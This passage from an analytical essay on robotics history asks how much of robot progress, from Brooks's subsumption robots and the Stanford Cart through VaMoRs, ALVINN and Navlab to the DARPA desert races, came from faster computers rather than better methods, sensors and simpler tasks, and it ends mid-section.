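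In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building the control program in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching things. Once it works, the programmer leaves it unchanged and adds a layer that makes the robot wander, then another that makes it head for distant places. All the layers run at once. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one, and if it produces nothing in time, the lower layer carries on. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

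*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the first robot of this kind, Allen, and its successors. Allen measured distances with sonar. Its lowest layer treated each echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance, then added up the forces to get a direction. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away without hitting anything. The next layer added a pull in a random direction about every ten seconds.

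Allen's program ran on a separate computer in the laboratory, but later robots built with the same method needed very little computing. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that could chase a moving object while keeping a short distance from it. Their whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred clock cycles a second. Squirt weighed about 50 grams and used 1,300 bytes of code to hide in dark corners and come out towards noises after they had stopped. Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs, though no part of its program tracked where all of them were.

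Brooks claimed that Allen did better than the Cart on comparable tasks "and with much less computation, even allowing for the different sensing modalities". He put no number on the allowance for sensors, so it is hard to judge. Allen's sonar gave distances almost directly, but the Cart's program had to work them out by matching points in television pictures, which took most of its computation. Brooks had written in 1986 that vision was much better than sonar for describing the world richly.

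Herbert, the most ambitious of the robots, shows the effect of the sensor more clearly. It wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. A laser scanner gave it a depth picture of 256 × 32 points every second, and four of its 24 small processors could each run about 30 instructions on every point. That comes to roughly a million instructions a second (256 × 32 × 30 × 4), about the same as the Cart's computer, although Herbert's 8-bit instructions each did less work. Yet Herbert got new depth measurements every second, while the Cart computed for minutes between moves, because Herbert's laser measured depth directly and left much less to compute.

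These robots are good evidence against a simple version of Moravec's theory. The computers of the 1980s were fast enough to steer a robot around a room without hitting anything, and the Cart had been slow partly because its designer chose a camera and a detailed model. Moravec could still say that insect-like behaviour on an insect-sized computer was about what his scale predicted. To refute him, Brooks needed to take the same approach much further without using much more computing power.

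### What the layers did not reach

In 1986 Brooks listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7, to guide his group's work on robots. The robots reached the lower ones. Allen avoided obstacles, wandered and explored (levels 0 to 2), and a later robot called Toto recognised landmarks, linked them into a map and found its way back to them (level 3). Herbert performed a task with one kind of object (part of level 5). None of the robots Brooks described in 1990 made plans to change their surroundings (level 6) or reasoned about how objects behave (level 7).

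Brooks expected the approach to extend eventually to human intelligence, and in 1991 he denied that he was exaggerating for effect. He argued that moving and perceiving are the hard part, because they took most of evolutionary history to develop, while writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand years. He also thought an elephant's intelligence was worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. But in 1990 his list of unsolved problems included how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively, and Herbert's arm alone already used 15.

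Erann Gat, who worked on robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a less hopeful account in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). He recalls that Brooks's robots were "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while robots of the older kind were still planning, but he also describes an apparent "capability ceiling". Herbert was very unreliable, with no record of it ever fetching a can without a mistake, yet no later robot built purely on Brooks's principles had matched it.

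Gat suggested that the cause was the lack of a way to manage complexity. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers separately, and a small change near the bottom could mean redoing the whole controller. Faster processors would not have fixed this fault in the method.

Gat's own example supports this diagnosis. Tooth, a robot from 1989, had two 8-bit processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light. Herbert had 24 processors, though Gat grants that its task was much harder. Tooth's upper layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding them. Tooth and its outdoor successor, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing. Better organisation had made the robots reliable on very small computers, which is the sort of gain McCarthy had been asking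 for.

But Tooth could do only one job, and changing the job meant rewriting the program. Around 1990 at least three groups solved this in much the same way. They kept fast reflexes at the bottom, put a slow planner at the top, and added a middle layer that chose which reflexes to use. The planner did the long searches that Brooks had wanted to do without. Robots that could take on different tasks therefore needed that computation again, but with the reflexes they no longer had to stand still while it ran.

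Brooks had a practical reason to keep computation small. He had decided that his robots should carry all their own computers, and he found that the electrical power available for computing was roughly proportional to a robot's weight. He also argued in 1991 that faster computers had made researchers feel they were making progress by letting AI programs search more and more possibilities. If hardware had stopped improving for a long time, he wrote, the weakness of search would soon have been exposed.

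Brooks remembered a dramatic increase in the processing power available to researchers at good laboratories around 1970. This is nearly the reverse of Moravec's history, in which AI programs had just been through a thirty-year freeze in computing power. The accounts may differ partly because Moravec counted the power available to a single program, whereas Brooks also had in mind time-sharing, which let people work at a computer continuously. Neither gives year-by-year figures for what typical researchers used, which would be needed to settle the matter.

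### The bitter lesson

The argument returned in March 2019, when neural networks had overtaken most hand-designed methods. Richard Sutton had spent his career on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He named two methods that seem to go on improving however much computation they get, search and learning, and gave four cases:

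- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue won with massive, deep search instead.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Success came about 20 years after chess, from search combined with learning, in which a program played against itself to learn to judge who was winning.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
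- In vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Neural networks dropped nearly all of this and performed much better.

Sutton argues that over the few years of a typical project, the available computing power seems fixed, so the quickest way to get a better result is to build in what people know about the problem. He says this always helps at first. But over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated and less able to use the extra power. Progress then levels off until somebody tries a simpler method at a larger scale.

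Sutton's position differs slightly from Moravec's in 1976, because Sutton does not claim that the right methods were known all along. He writes that in speech recognition computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so a better method was needed too. He advises researchers on which methods to look for as computing gets cheaper, and a person could accept that advice while believing that such methods are hard to find.

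In 1991 Brooks predicted that faster computers alone would not bring success at Go with the methods used for chess, because the game has too many possible moves and nobody could write a good rule for judging a position. He was right that Go would need a new technique, but he expected it to be much closer to human thought. By Sutton's account, the new technique was learning from self-play, with even more computation.

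### What Brooks thought Sutton had left out

Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He began with image labelling, one of the most celebrated successes of neural networks. The networks used for it were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture. People designed them this way because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

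Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few human ideas that modern networks still use. He and Brooks agreed about what was in the network, but Sutton was impressed by how much hand-designed knowledge had been removed, and Brooks by how much convolution still contributed. If Brooks's guess about how much computation convolution saves is anywhere near right, it helped as much as decades of hardware improvement.

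Brooks also argued that learning had moved human work elsewhere instead of removing it. He gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Even from tens of millions of pictures, the network had not learned to recognise a surface's colour under changing light. Engineers could build that ability in or collect and label enough pictures to teach it, and Brooks thought the second was "just as much building knowledge in". People also had to design a network and a training method for most new problems.

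This is a good objection to the claim that computation did it alone, but labelling pictures is a different kind of work from designing a vision system by hand. Almost anyone can say whether a picture contains a stop sign, and a company can hire more people to do it. Working out how to recover a surface's true colour takes a specialist, who may not succeed. Moving the human work from hard ideas to routine labour could therefore be a gain even if the hours stayed the same.

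Brooks also argued that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. Moore's law was slowing, he said, and some chip designers reported that the time for a single chip's computing power to double was going from one year to twenty. He added that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. One reader replied that the comparison ignored training time, since a person may take 10,000 hours to master a skill and a machine a few hours or days. Brooks answered that 10,000 hours was the time needed to become an expert, and that children learn in seconds many concepts that some networks need millions of examples to learn.

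The slowing of Moore's law is the most damaging of these points if it holds, because Sutton's whole explanation depends on computing getting much cheaper. The power problem seems to have eased since 2019, at least for robots. NVIDIA's robot computer, Jetson Thor, stays within 130 watts. It uses coarse four-bit arithmetic, which is close to what Brooks predicted when he wrote that chip designers would have to find clever ways to cut power without changing the results.

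Sutton's cases show that in four important fields, methods that could use more computation overtook methods that relied on detailed human knowledge. They do not show how much of the improvement came from hardware, or that the winning methods would have been useless earlier. He chose the cases because they were prominent, and did not count general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. None of the four fields is robotics, where a machine cannot practise as fast as a chess program can play against itself.

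Brooks shows that people still had to design every one of these systems, and that a fair comparison should include their work. But computing power could still have set the pace. If engineers could supply the network designs and the labels fairly soon after fast enough computers arrived, their work was necessary but did not delay progress. To show that ideas set the pace, Brooks would need cases in which a missing idea delayed progress for years after the hardware was ready. Tooth is a small example, but Brooks's 2019 essay does not offer one.

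### Are language models an example?

Many people have since cited Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton is not convinced. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that whether these models were a case of the bitter lesson was "an interesting question". They use massive computation, he said, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge through text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the lesson.

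Sutton objected that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. He quoted McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and argued that predicting the next piece of text is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Patel replied that developers also train these models with rewards, and that the models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". If Sutton is right, his objection matters more for robots than for programs that write proofs.

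Patel also asked why a developer could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they began with. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, Patel compared human text with fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He expected language models to reach human-level AI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision.

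Elsewhere in the interview, Sutton came close to Brooks's view of human labour. He said that nothing in standard neural network training makes the networks good at applying what they have learned to new situations. When they do this well, he said, it is because researchers kept trying different designs until one worked: "The researchers did it." He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

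## What took robots from crossing a room to crossing a country?

In 2000 Moravec compared the Stanford Cart, which took five hours to cross a room, with vehicles that had driven "mostly unaided, across entire countries", and attributed the improvement to faster computers.

Faster computers explain only part of the increase in speed. Moravec gives the Cart's distance as 30 metres, which over five hours is about 0.0017 metres per second. Motorway traffic moves at about 27 metres per second, some 16,000 times as fast. But Moravec put the computing power used on the long Navlab drives at 100 MIPS, only about 100 times that of the Cart's computer. Even if speed rises in proportion to computing power, a factor of about 160 remains unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, hardware then accounts for a little under half of the gain.

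Other figures from Moravec widen the gap. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes courses of about 20 metres, and he later rated the Cart's computer, a DEC KL-10, at 1.5 MIPS. With those numbers, the speed ratio is about 24,000 and the computing power ratio is 67, which leaves a factor of about 360 unexplained.

### Where the Cart's time went

At each stop the Cart slid its camera along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, such as corners, and searched for them in the other eight. A near object shifts further between pictures than a distant one, so the program could estimate a patch's distance from each of the 36 possible pairs of pictures. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to outweigh the wrong ones. The program then planned a path around everything it had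 located, drove the Cart about 0.75 metres and started again.

Moravec got the idea for the sliding camera from lizards. An earlier version of the program compared pictures taken as the Cart rolled forward, and it got the Cart's motion wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time, too often for a journey of twenty moves. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, recalls noticing that some small lizards he was keeping swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built a mechanism that moved the camera in the same way, and it "broke the back of the problem". Shakey and a rover at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used laser rangefinders, whereas Moravec wrote that his own system used "less hardware and more computation".

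The Cart's fifteen minutes for each metre fell into three roughly equal parts. The program spent about five minutes getting usable pictures, because the faulty digitiser that turned the television signal into numbers often lost lines or let the image roll. To make up for this, the program captured 30 raw pictures for every good one and averaged those that agreed. Finding and matching patches took another five minutes. Updating the map, planning the route and drawing diagrams of the results took the last five.

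The Cart's failures also had more than one cause. It did well on two long indoor runs but lost track of its position outdoors, where shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops. Moravec later found that the program had ignored its own prediction of how far each command would move the Cart. When he added the prediction and reran the program on the recorded outdoor pictures, nearly all the position errors disappeared. He wrote that, in retrospect, the fault might count as "a trivial bug". But he also named limited computation as one of the two main obstacles to taking the work further, because it made experiments so long. A run took five hours, which made a bug like this much harder to find.

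### The Cart's method on other computers

Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1980, and colleagues there developed the Cart's method into a system called FIDO ("Find Instead of Destroy Objects"). *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array Machine* (Clune, Crisman and colleagues, 1987) gives FIDO's time per step on four computers. Moravec's ratings are available for three of them.

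| Computer | Computing power | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| DEC KL-10 (the Cart) | 1.5 MIPS | 15 minutes |
| VAX 780 | 1 MIPS | 35 seconds |
| Sun 3 | About 1 MIPS | 8.5 seconds |
| Warp | Peak of 100 million floating-point operations per second | 4.8 seconds |

Between the KL-10 and the Sun 3, the time per step fell about a hundredfold with no increase in computing power. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, since the VAX version moved only half a metre per step, and Moravec's rating of the Sun may be too low. But even if the Sun was three times as fast as he thought and its steps were half as long, the improvement would still be nearly twentyfold.

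Some of this gain came from better equipment. With reliable cameras, FIDO needed two pictures at each stop instead of nine. A new outdoor robot, Terragator, was expected to carry out its commands much more accurately than the Cart, so Crisman removed the part of the program that worked out how far the robot had really moved. The rest came from software, including a faster route planner and a general clean-up of the code.

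The Warp, an experimental parallel computer, had ten processors that could in theory perform 100 million floating-point operations per second, but it was less than twice as fast as the Sun 3 because only some of the program suited it. For example, the routine that made smaller copies of each picture mostly moved numbers around, so it could use only a quarter of the machine's peak speed.

Clune and colleagues nevertheless agree with Moravec that slow programs allow too few trials. Running on the Warp, FIDO drove continuously at about 10 centimetres a second, and a person could watch it make a mistake and try again. That was roughly 60 to 90 times the Cart's speed, but motorway traffic was still 270 times faster.

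### Following a road instead of mapping a room

The Cart itself had gone much faster on an easier task. Before attempting obstacle avoidance, Moravec wrote a program that drove it straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon. The program ran on the KA-10, an older computer than the KL-10, and took at most 15 seconds per move. It moved the Cart a quarter of a metre when the Cart was drifting off course, and repeatedly doubled that distance, "up to many meters", when all went well. A quarter of a metre every 15 seconds is ten times the speed of the obstacle runs. Four metres every 15 seconds would be 160 times their speed, which happens to equal the factor that computing power leaves unexplained.

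An experiment in Japan shows the effect of the task even more clearly. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) describes a car that Tsugawa and colleagues reported in 1979, the year of the Cart's long runs. It followed guide rails beside its track for a short distance at about 10 kilometres an hour, about 1,700 times the Cart's speed. It used no mainframe, only two cameras and partly analogue electronics with hard-wired logic, all on board.

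A road-following program has less to detect than the Cart's program did. The Cart's program had no information about what was in the room, so it had to search whole pictures for anything solid. A road-following program can assume that there is a road ahead with two edges, and that the road will look much as it did a moment ago. If the road is clear, the program only has to find the edges.

### The motorway in a few small windows

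Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, made full use of these assumptions. In 1987 his group's five-ton van, VaMoRs, drove itself at 96 kilometres an hour on a new stretch of Autobahn, more than 20 kilometres long, that was still closed to the public. The computer controlled both speed and steering (Dickmanns, 2002). The engine limited the van's speed.

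Dickmanns had picked the Autobahn because it was visually simple. It has no crossroads, traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists, and German engineers build its bends from a standard curve called a clothoid, whose curvature changes steadily with distance. On flat ground, two numbers therefore describe the shape of the road ahead, its curvature at the car's position and the rate at which that curvature changes.

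VaMoRs repeated the same cycle every 80 milliseconds:

1. From its current estimates of the road and the van's motion, the program predicted where the edges of the lane would appear in the next picture.
2. It looked for them only there, in windows of 32 × 32 pixels, and ignored the rest.
3. It used the difference between the predicted and actual positions to correct its estimates.

Control engineers already used this kind of correction, known as a Kalman filter, to track aircraft and machinery, and Dickmanns extended it to pictures. Because the estimates summed up everything learned from earlier pictures, the computer could throw those pictures away.

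Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, contrasted this approach with "brute force" and its "notorious MIPS" (millions of instructions per second). They reckoned that the useful parts of a picture often covered less than a tenth of it, so a computer that treated every pixel alike could waste 90 per cent of its effort. Their applications never needed more than about ten features at once. They cited an estimate that dividing a picture into objects takes 1,000 operations per pixel. With 100,000 pixels every 80 milliseconds, that would require about 1,250 MIPS.

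VaMoRs carried about a dozen 16-bit Intel processors, mostly 8086s, each running at less than 1 MIPS. Moravec's figure of 10 MIPS for "early self-driving vans" is, if anything, generous. In a 1992 paper in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, Dickmanns's group credited the model of the road and its motion for what the van achieved with "that low computing power".

The method works only above a minimum speed. The longer the computer takes over each picture, the further the edges move before the next one, so it has to search a larger area and falls further behind. Dickmanns therefore insisted on processing at least about ten pictures a second and simplified the task until his processors could keep up. He recalls that almost everyone else spent many seconds or even minutes on each picture and hoped that faster computers would eventually let them work in real time.

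Carnegie Mellon had such a group and a faster computer, the Warp. In the late 1980s, the group's conventional road-following program ran on the Warp and drove a van along a campus path at 1 metre per second. VaMoRs had gone nearly 27 times as fast with much less computing power. But VaMoRs drove on an empty motorway, while the campus path ran through woods in autumn sunshine, and Dickmanns himself writes that tree shadows gave the American vans special difficulty.

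### A network that learned to steer

Dean Pomerleau, then a student at Carnegie Mellon, let a program learn what to look for. *ALVINN* describes a neural network that took in a coarse camera picture of 30 × 32 points and an even coarser picture from a laser rangefinder. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs each stood for a turn of a different sharpness, and the other recorded whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings.

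Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads. It then steered the university's Navlab van for 400 metres along the wooded path at half a metre per second, using only a Sun workstation on board. That was half the speed of the conventional program, which ran on the Warp. ALVINN drove about 300 times as fast as the Cart, with about the same computing power if the workstation was a Sun 3.

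He also planned to train the network on real roads while a person drove, an early case of imitation learning. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so he foresaw that the network would never see how to get back after a mistake, and he suggested starting with simulated roads. A later version with only five intermediate units did learn from a human driver and reached 20 miles an hour.

ALVINN needed little computation to drive. Its first version had about 36,600 connections, each requiring one multiplication and one addition. At ten instructions per connection, a 1 MIPS computer could have made two to three steering decisions a second. With the later network, which had about 5,000 connections, the same computer could have made about twenty. Neither figure includes the computation needed to shrink the camera image.

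Training took more computation, but still not much. According to Pomerleau, half an hour of training produced a network that drove fairly well. He trained it on the Warp, which could have performed at most 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations in that time. A computer that performed a million operations per second would need about two days to do the same work.

So Stanford's KL-10 could probably have trained and run ALVINN in 1979. Researchers mainly lacked the training method, back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's error to adjust each connection. Most learned of it only in 1986. This is a better example than any Brooks gave of an idea that arrived years after a computer that could have used it. The example's weakness is that Pomerleau presumably needed more than one attempt to get the design right, and each training run would have taken three weeks on a shared mainframe with a tenth of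 the machine for each user.

The fast computer also did work that would otherwise have taken skilled programmers, much as Sutton later said computing power would. Pomerleau writes that Carnegie Mellon's vision groups had spent "many months" developing and adjusting conventional programs to reach a similar standard.

### What the computer did in 1995

ALVINN did not drive across the United States. According to Jalopnik, Pomerleau abandoned it after having an idea during a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, and wrote its replacement, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), in the first four or five months of 1995. RALPH soon matched ALVINN on local roads. Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, then looked for more roads to test it on.

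Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues used a portable computer that ran off the minivan's cigarette lighter. Their 1995 paper, *PANS*, reports that the equipment had steered for more than 6,000 miles in six months. On the crossing, RALPH found the road in video images, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* reports that it steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent.

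The 98 per cent figure refers to steering alone. The two men worked the throttle and brake, so they decided when to slow down for the car in front. The Cart had the harder job in that respect, because its program alone controlled when it moved, when it stopped and how it got round a chair.

German vehicles were also covering long distances by then. Roos writes on the History channel's website that another of Dickmanns's cars drove more than 1,050 miles from Germany to Denmark, at up to 111 miles an hour.

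Pomerleau did not think the crossing had come close to solving fully autonomous driving. Twenty years later, he told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015) that his team had expected in 1995 that it was 10 to 20 years away, and that it was probably still five or ten years from the market.

### Dividing up the factor of 16,000

Computation per metre is a fairer measure than speed because it accounts for the power of each computer. The table shows each robot's computing power in instructions per second divided by its speed in metres per second, using Moravec's ratings where he gives them. The result is the computation available per metre, which may be more than the robot needed.

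| Robot | Work done by the computer | Speed (m/s) | MIPS | Instructions per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cart, 1979 | Find obstacles, plan a route, drive | 0.001 to 0.002 | 1 to 1.5 | About 1 billion |
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Steer and control speed on an empty motorway | 27 | Up to 10 | Up to 400,000 |
| ALVINN, late 1980s | Steer along a campus path | 0.5 | About 1 | About 2 million |
| Navlab 5, 1995 | Steer on public roads | About 27 | 100 | About 4 million |

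The three road followers used hundreds or thousands of times less computation per metre than the Cart. Most of that saving came from the change of task, since Moravec's horizon tracker and Tsugawa's car had already achieved savings of that size with 1970s electronics. Dickmanns then used prediction and small windows to reach 96 kilometres an hour, up from Tsugawa's 10, though he also had better processors. The effects of software and processors can't be separated precisely because nobody ran VaMoRs's program on the Cart's computer or the Cart's program in VaMoRs.

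The table also shows that Navlab 5's extra computing power did not make it faster than VaMoRs, which had reached the same speed eight years earlier with a tenth of the MIPS. Navlab 5 instead handled thousands of miles of ordinary road, with traffic and markings that varied from state to state. Similarly, Dickmanns's group added more powerful Intel 80386 processors to VaMoRs after 1987, and according to the 1992 paper, the new processors made road recognition "much more robust" when trees cast shadows across the road.

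Moravec's theory looks stronger if it says that hardware made robots this reliable, rather than that it made them faster. But he compares two different tasks, crossing a room and crossing a country, so his comparison doesn't measure reliability. It is dramatic mostly because the tasks differ.

### Mapping clutter again with 1,000 MIPS

A better test of Moravec's theory is to follow one task over time, which his own later work makes possible. In the 1980s his laboratory developed the evidence grid, a map that divides space into cells and records the evidence that each is empty or occupied. One sonar echo or camera measurement may be wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of measurements. Flat grids guided many robots in the following decade. A three-dimensional grid was about 1,000 times as rich and seemed to need far too much computation, until Moravec found a way to cut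 the computation a hundredfold in 1992. He attributes the saving to economies of scale "and other tricks".

Between 1999 and 2003 his group added learning. The program projected pictures taken from several positions into a trial map and compared the colours they gave each occupied cell. If the map is right, each of these cells is part of a real object, so it should look about the same colour from every side. The program adjusted its assumptions about the cameras to reduce the colour differences, and the maps improved greatly.

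Each view gave about 10,000 distance measurements. Moravec thought a robot processing just over one view a second on a 1,000 MIPS computer could move indoors at up to two feet (0.6 metres) per second. That is about 370 times the Cart's speed, using his figure of 30 metres for the distance it travelled, with about 1,000 times the computing power. The robot would therefore need about 1.6 billion instructions per metre, more than the Cart used.

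When the task stayed roughly the same, speed rose no faster than computing power. The hundredfold saving went into making better maps. The Cart located about 30 points at each stop, and the new program measured about 330 times as many distances in each view. Speed and detail together rose by a factor of about 120,000 (370 × 330), close to the product of the hardware gain and the 1992 saving (1,000 × 100). The match is partly luck, because Moravec measured the saving against earlier ways of filling a three-dimensional grid, not against the Cart's program. But if these round numbers are right, hardware accounts for three fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale and better methods for two fifths.

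Neither the added computing power nor the new methods would have been enough alone. With 1,000 MIPS and the old methods, the robot would have moved at 6 millimetres a second, less than four times the Cart's speed. With 1 MIPS and the new methods, it would have needed about 17 minutes for each view.

### Which of these methods could have run at 1 MIPS?

A supporter of Moravec could reply that clever methods are useful only once a computer can run them fast enough. This is true of some of the methods above, but not all.

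Line following needed the least computing power. Rod Schmidt, the first student to drive the Cart by computer, got it to follow a white line in real time on a PDP-6, with the motors turned down very low. It worked occasionally, and even this simple program strained the computer. ALVINN apparently ran at 1 MIPS too.

VaMoRs could probably have made its drive with a 1 MIPS computer, but more slowly. If it had 10 MIPS in 1987, the weaker computer would have taken 0.8 seconds per cycle instead of 0.08. To travel the same two metres per cycle, the van would have had to slow down to about 10 kilometres an hour, which is still some 1,600 times as fast as the Cart.

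The PDP-10 could not handle three-dimensional grids. Besides taking 17 minutes per view, Moravec's program used hundreds of megabytes of memory, and the PDP-10 had little more than one. He was right in this case that computing power, along with memory, held the work back, and waiting longer for results would not have helped.

The size of the computer is a better argument for hardware than its speed. In 1979 a 1 MIPS computer was a mainframe, far too big for the Cart to carry. Dickmanns writes that the 16-bit microprocessors of the early 1980s first made it realistic to consider giving a road vehicle vision with flexible digital processing on board. VaMoRs carried its processors in a standard equipment rack and a generator to power them. By 1995 a cigarette lighter could supply enough power. In his account of the thirty-year freeze, Moravec counts only the MIPS available to each program, so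 he leaves out these reductions in size and power. For a machine that has to carry its own computer, shrinking it from a roomful of equipment to a rack may have mattered as much as going from 1 MIPS to 10.

Even Dickmanns, who did so much with little computing power, was counting on better hardware. When he moved to Munich in 1975, he expected microprocessors to become ten times as powerful every four or five years, about the time a German student needed for a doctorate. Over five or so generations of students, they would become a million times as powerful. He chose to work on real-time vision partly because of that forecast.

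## What made driverless vehicles work after 2004?

In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. Once a vehicle left the start, nobody could steer it, or work its throttle and brake as the researchers on Navlab 5 had done. DARPA held the race twice, in March 2004 and October 2005, with very different results. The two races come close to a natural experiment, because whatever made the difference must have changed in the nineteen months between them.

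Fifteen vehicles started a 142-mile race in 2004, and none got further than about 5 per cent of the way. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes the one that went furthest, Sandstorm, a military Humvee from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team. In 2005, 23 vehicles started and five finished. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the winner, a Volkswagen that a team led by Stanford University had fitted with sensors and computers.

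| | Sandstorm, 2004 | Stanley, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles (the whole course) |
| Time | 25 minutes | 6 hours 54 minutes |
| Average speed | Over 15 mph | 19.1 mph |
| Top speed | 36 mph | 38 mph |
| Computers in use | Three with two Xeon processors each, four of Pentium III class | Three Pentium M machines, plus one to record data |

Stanley was hardly faster than Sandstorm, but it kept going. The second race had a different course, more entrants and twice the prize money. But DARPA told the teams both times that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the route, so the second course was probably not easier by enough to explain the result.

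### Did the computers get faster?

At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, computing power for a given price would have tripled between the races. At the slower rate that Grace estimated, it would have increased by a factor of about 2.5. Neither seems enough to explain the increase in distance from 7 miles to 132, and Stanley probably didn't use the extra computing power. Its computers, sensors and other added equipment drew about 500 watts, whereas the Red Team had designed Sandstorm's cooling to handle 4,000 watts.

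The Red Team chose Sandstorm's computers so that computational power "would not limit performance". According to Machine Design's *GPS and perception sensors guide the Red Team's driverless desert racer*, the team thought rugged military computers were too weak for real-time mapping and bought a high-end Itanium server. The server's four processors were supposed to simulate Sandstorm's motion over the ground ahead, but the server did nothing on race day because the team had run out of time to write the planning program that needed it.

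*CajunBot* describes a six-wheeled finalist in both races whose software needed even less computing power, just one 3.2 GHz Pentium 4. The vehicle covered 17 miles in 2005 before it failed to restart after a long pause, still more than twice Sandstorm's distance in 2004.

All this suggests that the computers of 2004 were already fast enough, but it doesn't show that those of 1995 were. Moravec's figures for 2000 and 2009 imply three or four thousand MIPS for a typical computer of 2005, so Stanley's three computers together had roughly 100 times the computing power that steered Navlab 5. Stanley planned its path ten times a second. With a hundredth of the computing power, the same program would have produced one plan every ten seconds, during which Stanley would have travelled about 85 metres at its average speed. Its lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead. To travel no more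 than that distance between plans, Stanley would have had to slow to about 5 mph, and it would have taken about 27 hours to finish the course instead of the ten DARPA allowed.

Computing power still limited Stanley's design in 2005. Its planner varied only how far and how sharply to shift left or right of a line along the course, because a richer search would have been too slow. So the hardware gains of the 1990s were probably necessary for the race, but they had already arrived before the 2004 race, which no vehicle finished.

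### What stopped Sandstorm

Urmson and colleagues went through Sandstorm's records and explained each of its accidents. Sandstorm hit three fence posts, although its laser had detected all of them. The program that adjusted its path treated an obstacle as if it were where the laser's current scan crossed the path, so it began to swerve in the wrong place. The program also responded too weakly, a problem the team had known about before the race.

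Sandstorm then hit a boulder that its laser had also detected. The route the team had prepared that morning ran about a metre left of the road's centre and allowed the vehicle a corridor only a metre wide at that point. The program could not leave the corridor to avoid the boulder.

Sandstorm's last accident happened at a hairpin bend. A sharp angle in the prepared route triggered a filter that threw away good laser data, so the vehicle followed satellite positions blindly, cut the corner and slid a wheel off the edge. It got stuck on a rock and spun its wheels for 400 seconds, melting the rubber off its front tyres.

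None of these accidents happened because a computer was too slow. Urmson and colleagues concluded that the program should build a map from many scans instead of reacting to one laser line at a time, and that they had needed more time for testing. Sandstorm entered again in 2005 and finished in about seven hours.

### Lasers did work that computers would have had to do

Stanley had five laser scanners on its roof, tilted to sweep the ground at different distances. Each took 181 distance measurements per scan and 75 scans a second, so together they supplied almost 68,000 measurements a second. A few years earlier, Moravec's program had needed a 1,000 MIPS computer to get just over 10,000 a second from cameras. At that rate, Stanley would have needed more than 6,000 MIPS, over half its computing power by the estimate above, to get as many measurements from cameras.

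The lasers therefore saved a great deal of computing, though they were neither computing power nor software. Thrun and colleagues tested a pair of stereo cameras and found them excellent at short range but less accurate than the lasers. They left the cameras off because they added so little. Satellite positioning also helped by locating the vehicle on a prescribed route to within a metre or so, which neither the Cart nor Navlab 5 could do.

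But Sandstorm already had lasers and satellite positioning in 2004. Sensors largely explain why these vehicles could attempt a desert course at all, but they explain much less about why the vehicles succeeded only on the second attempt.

### Allowing for error

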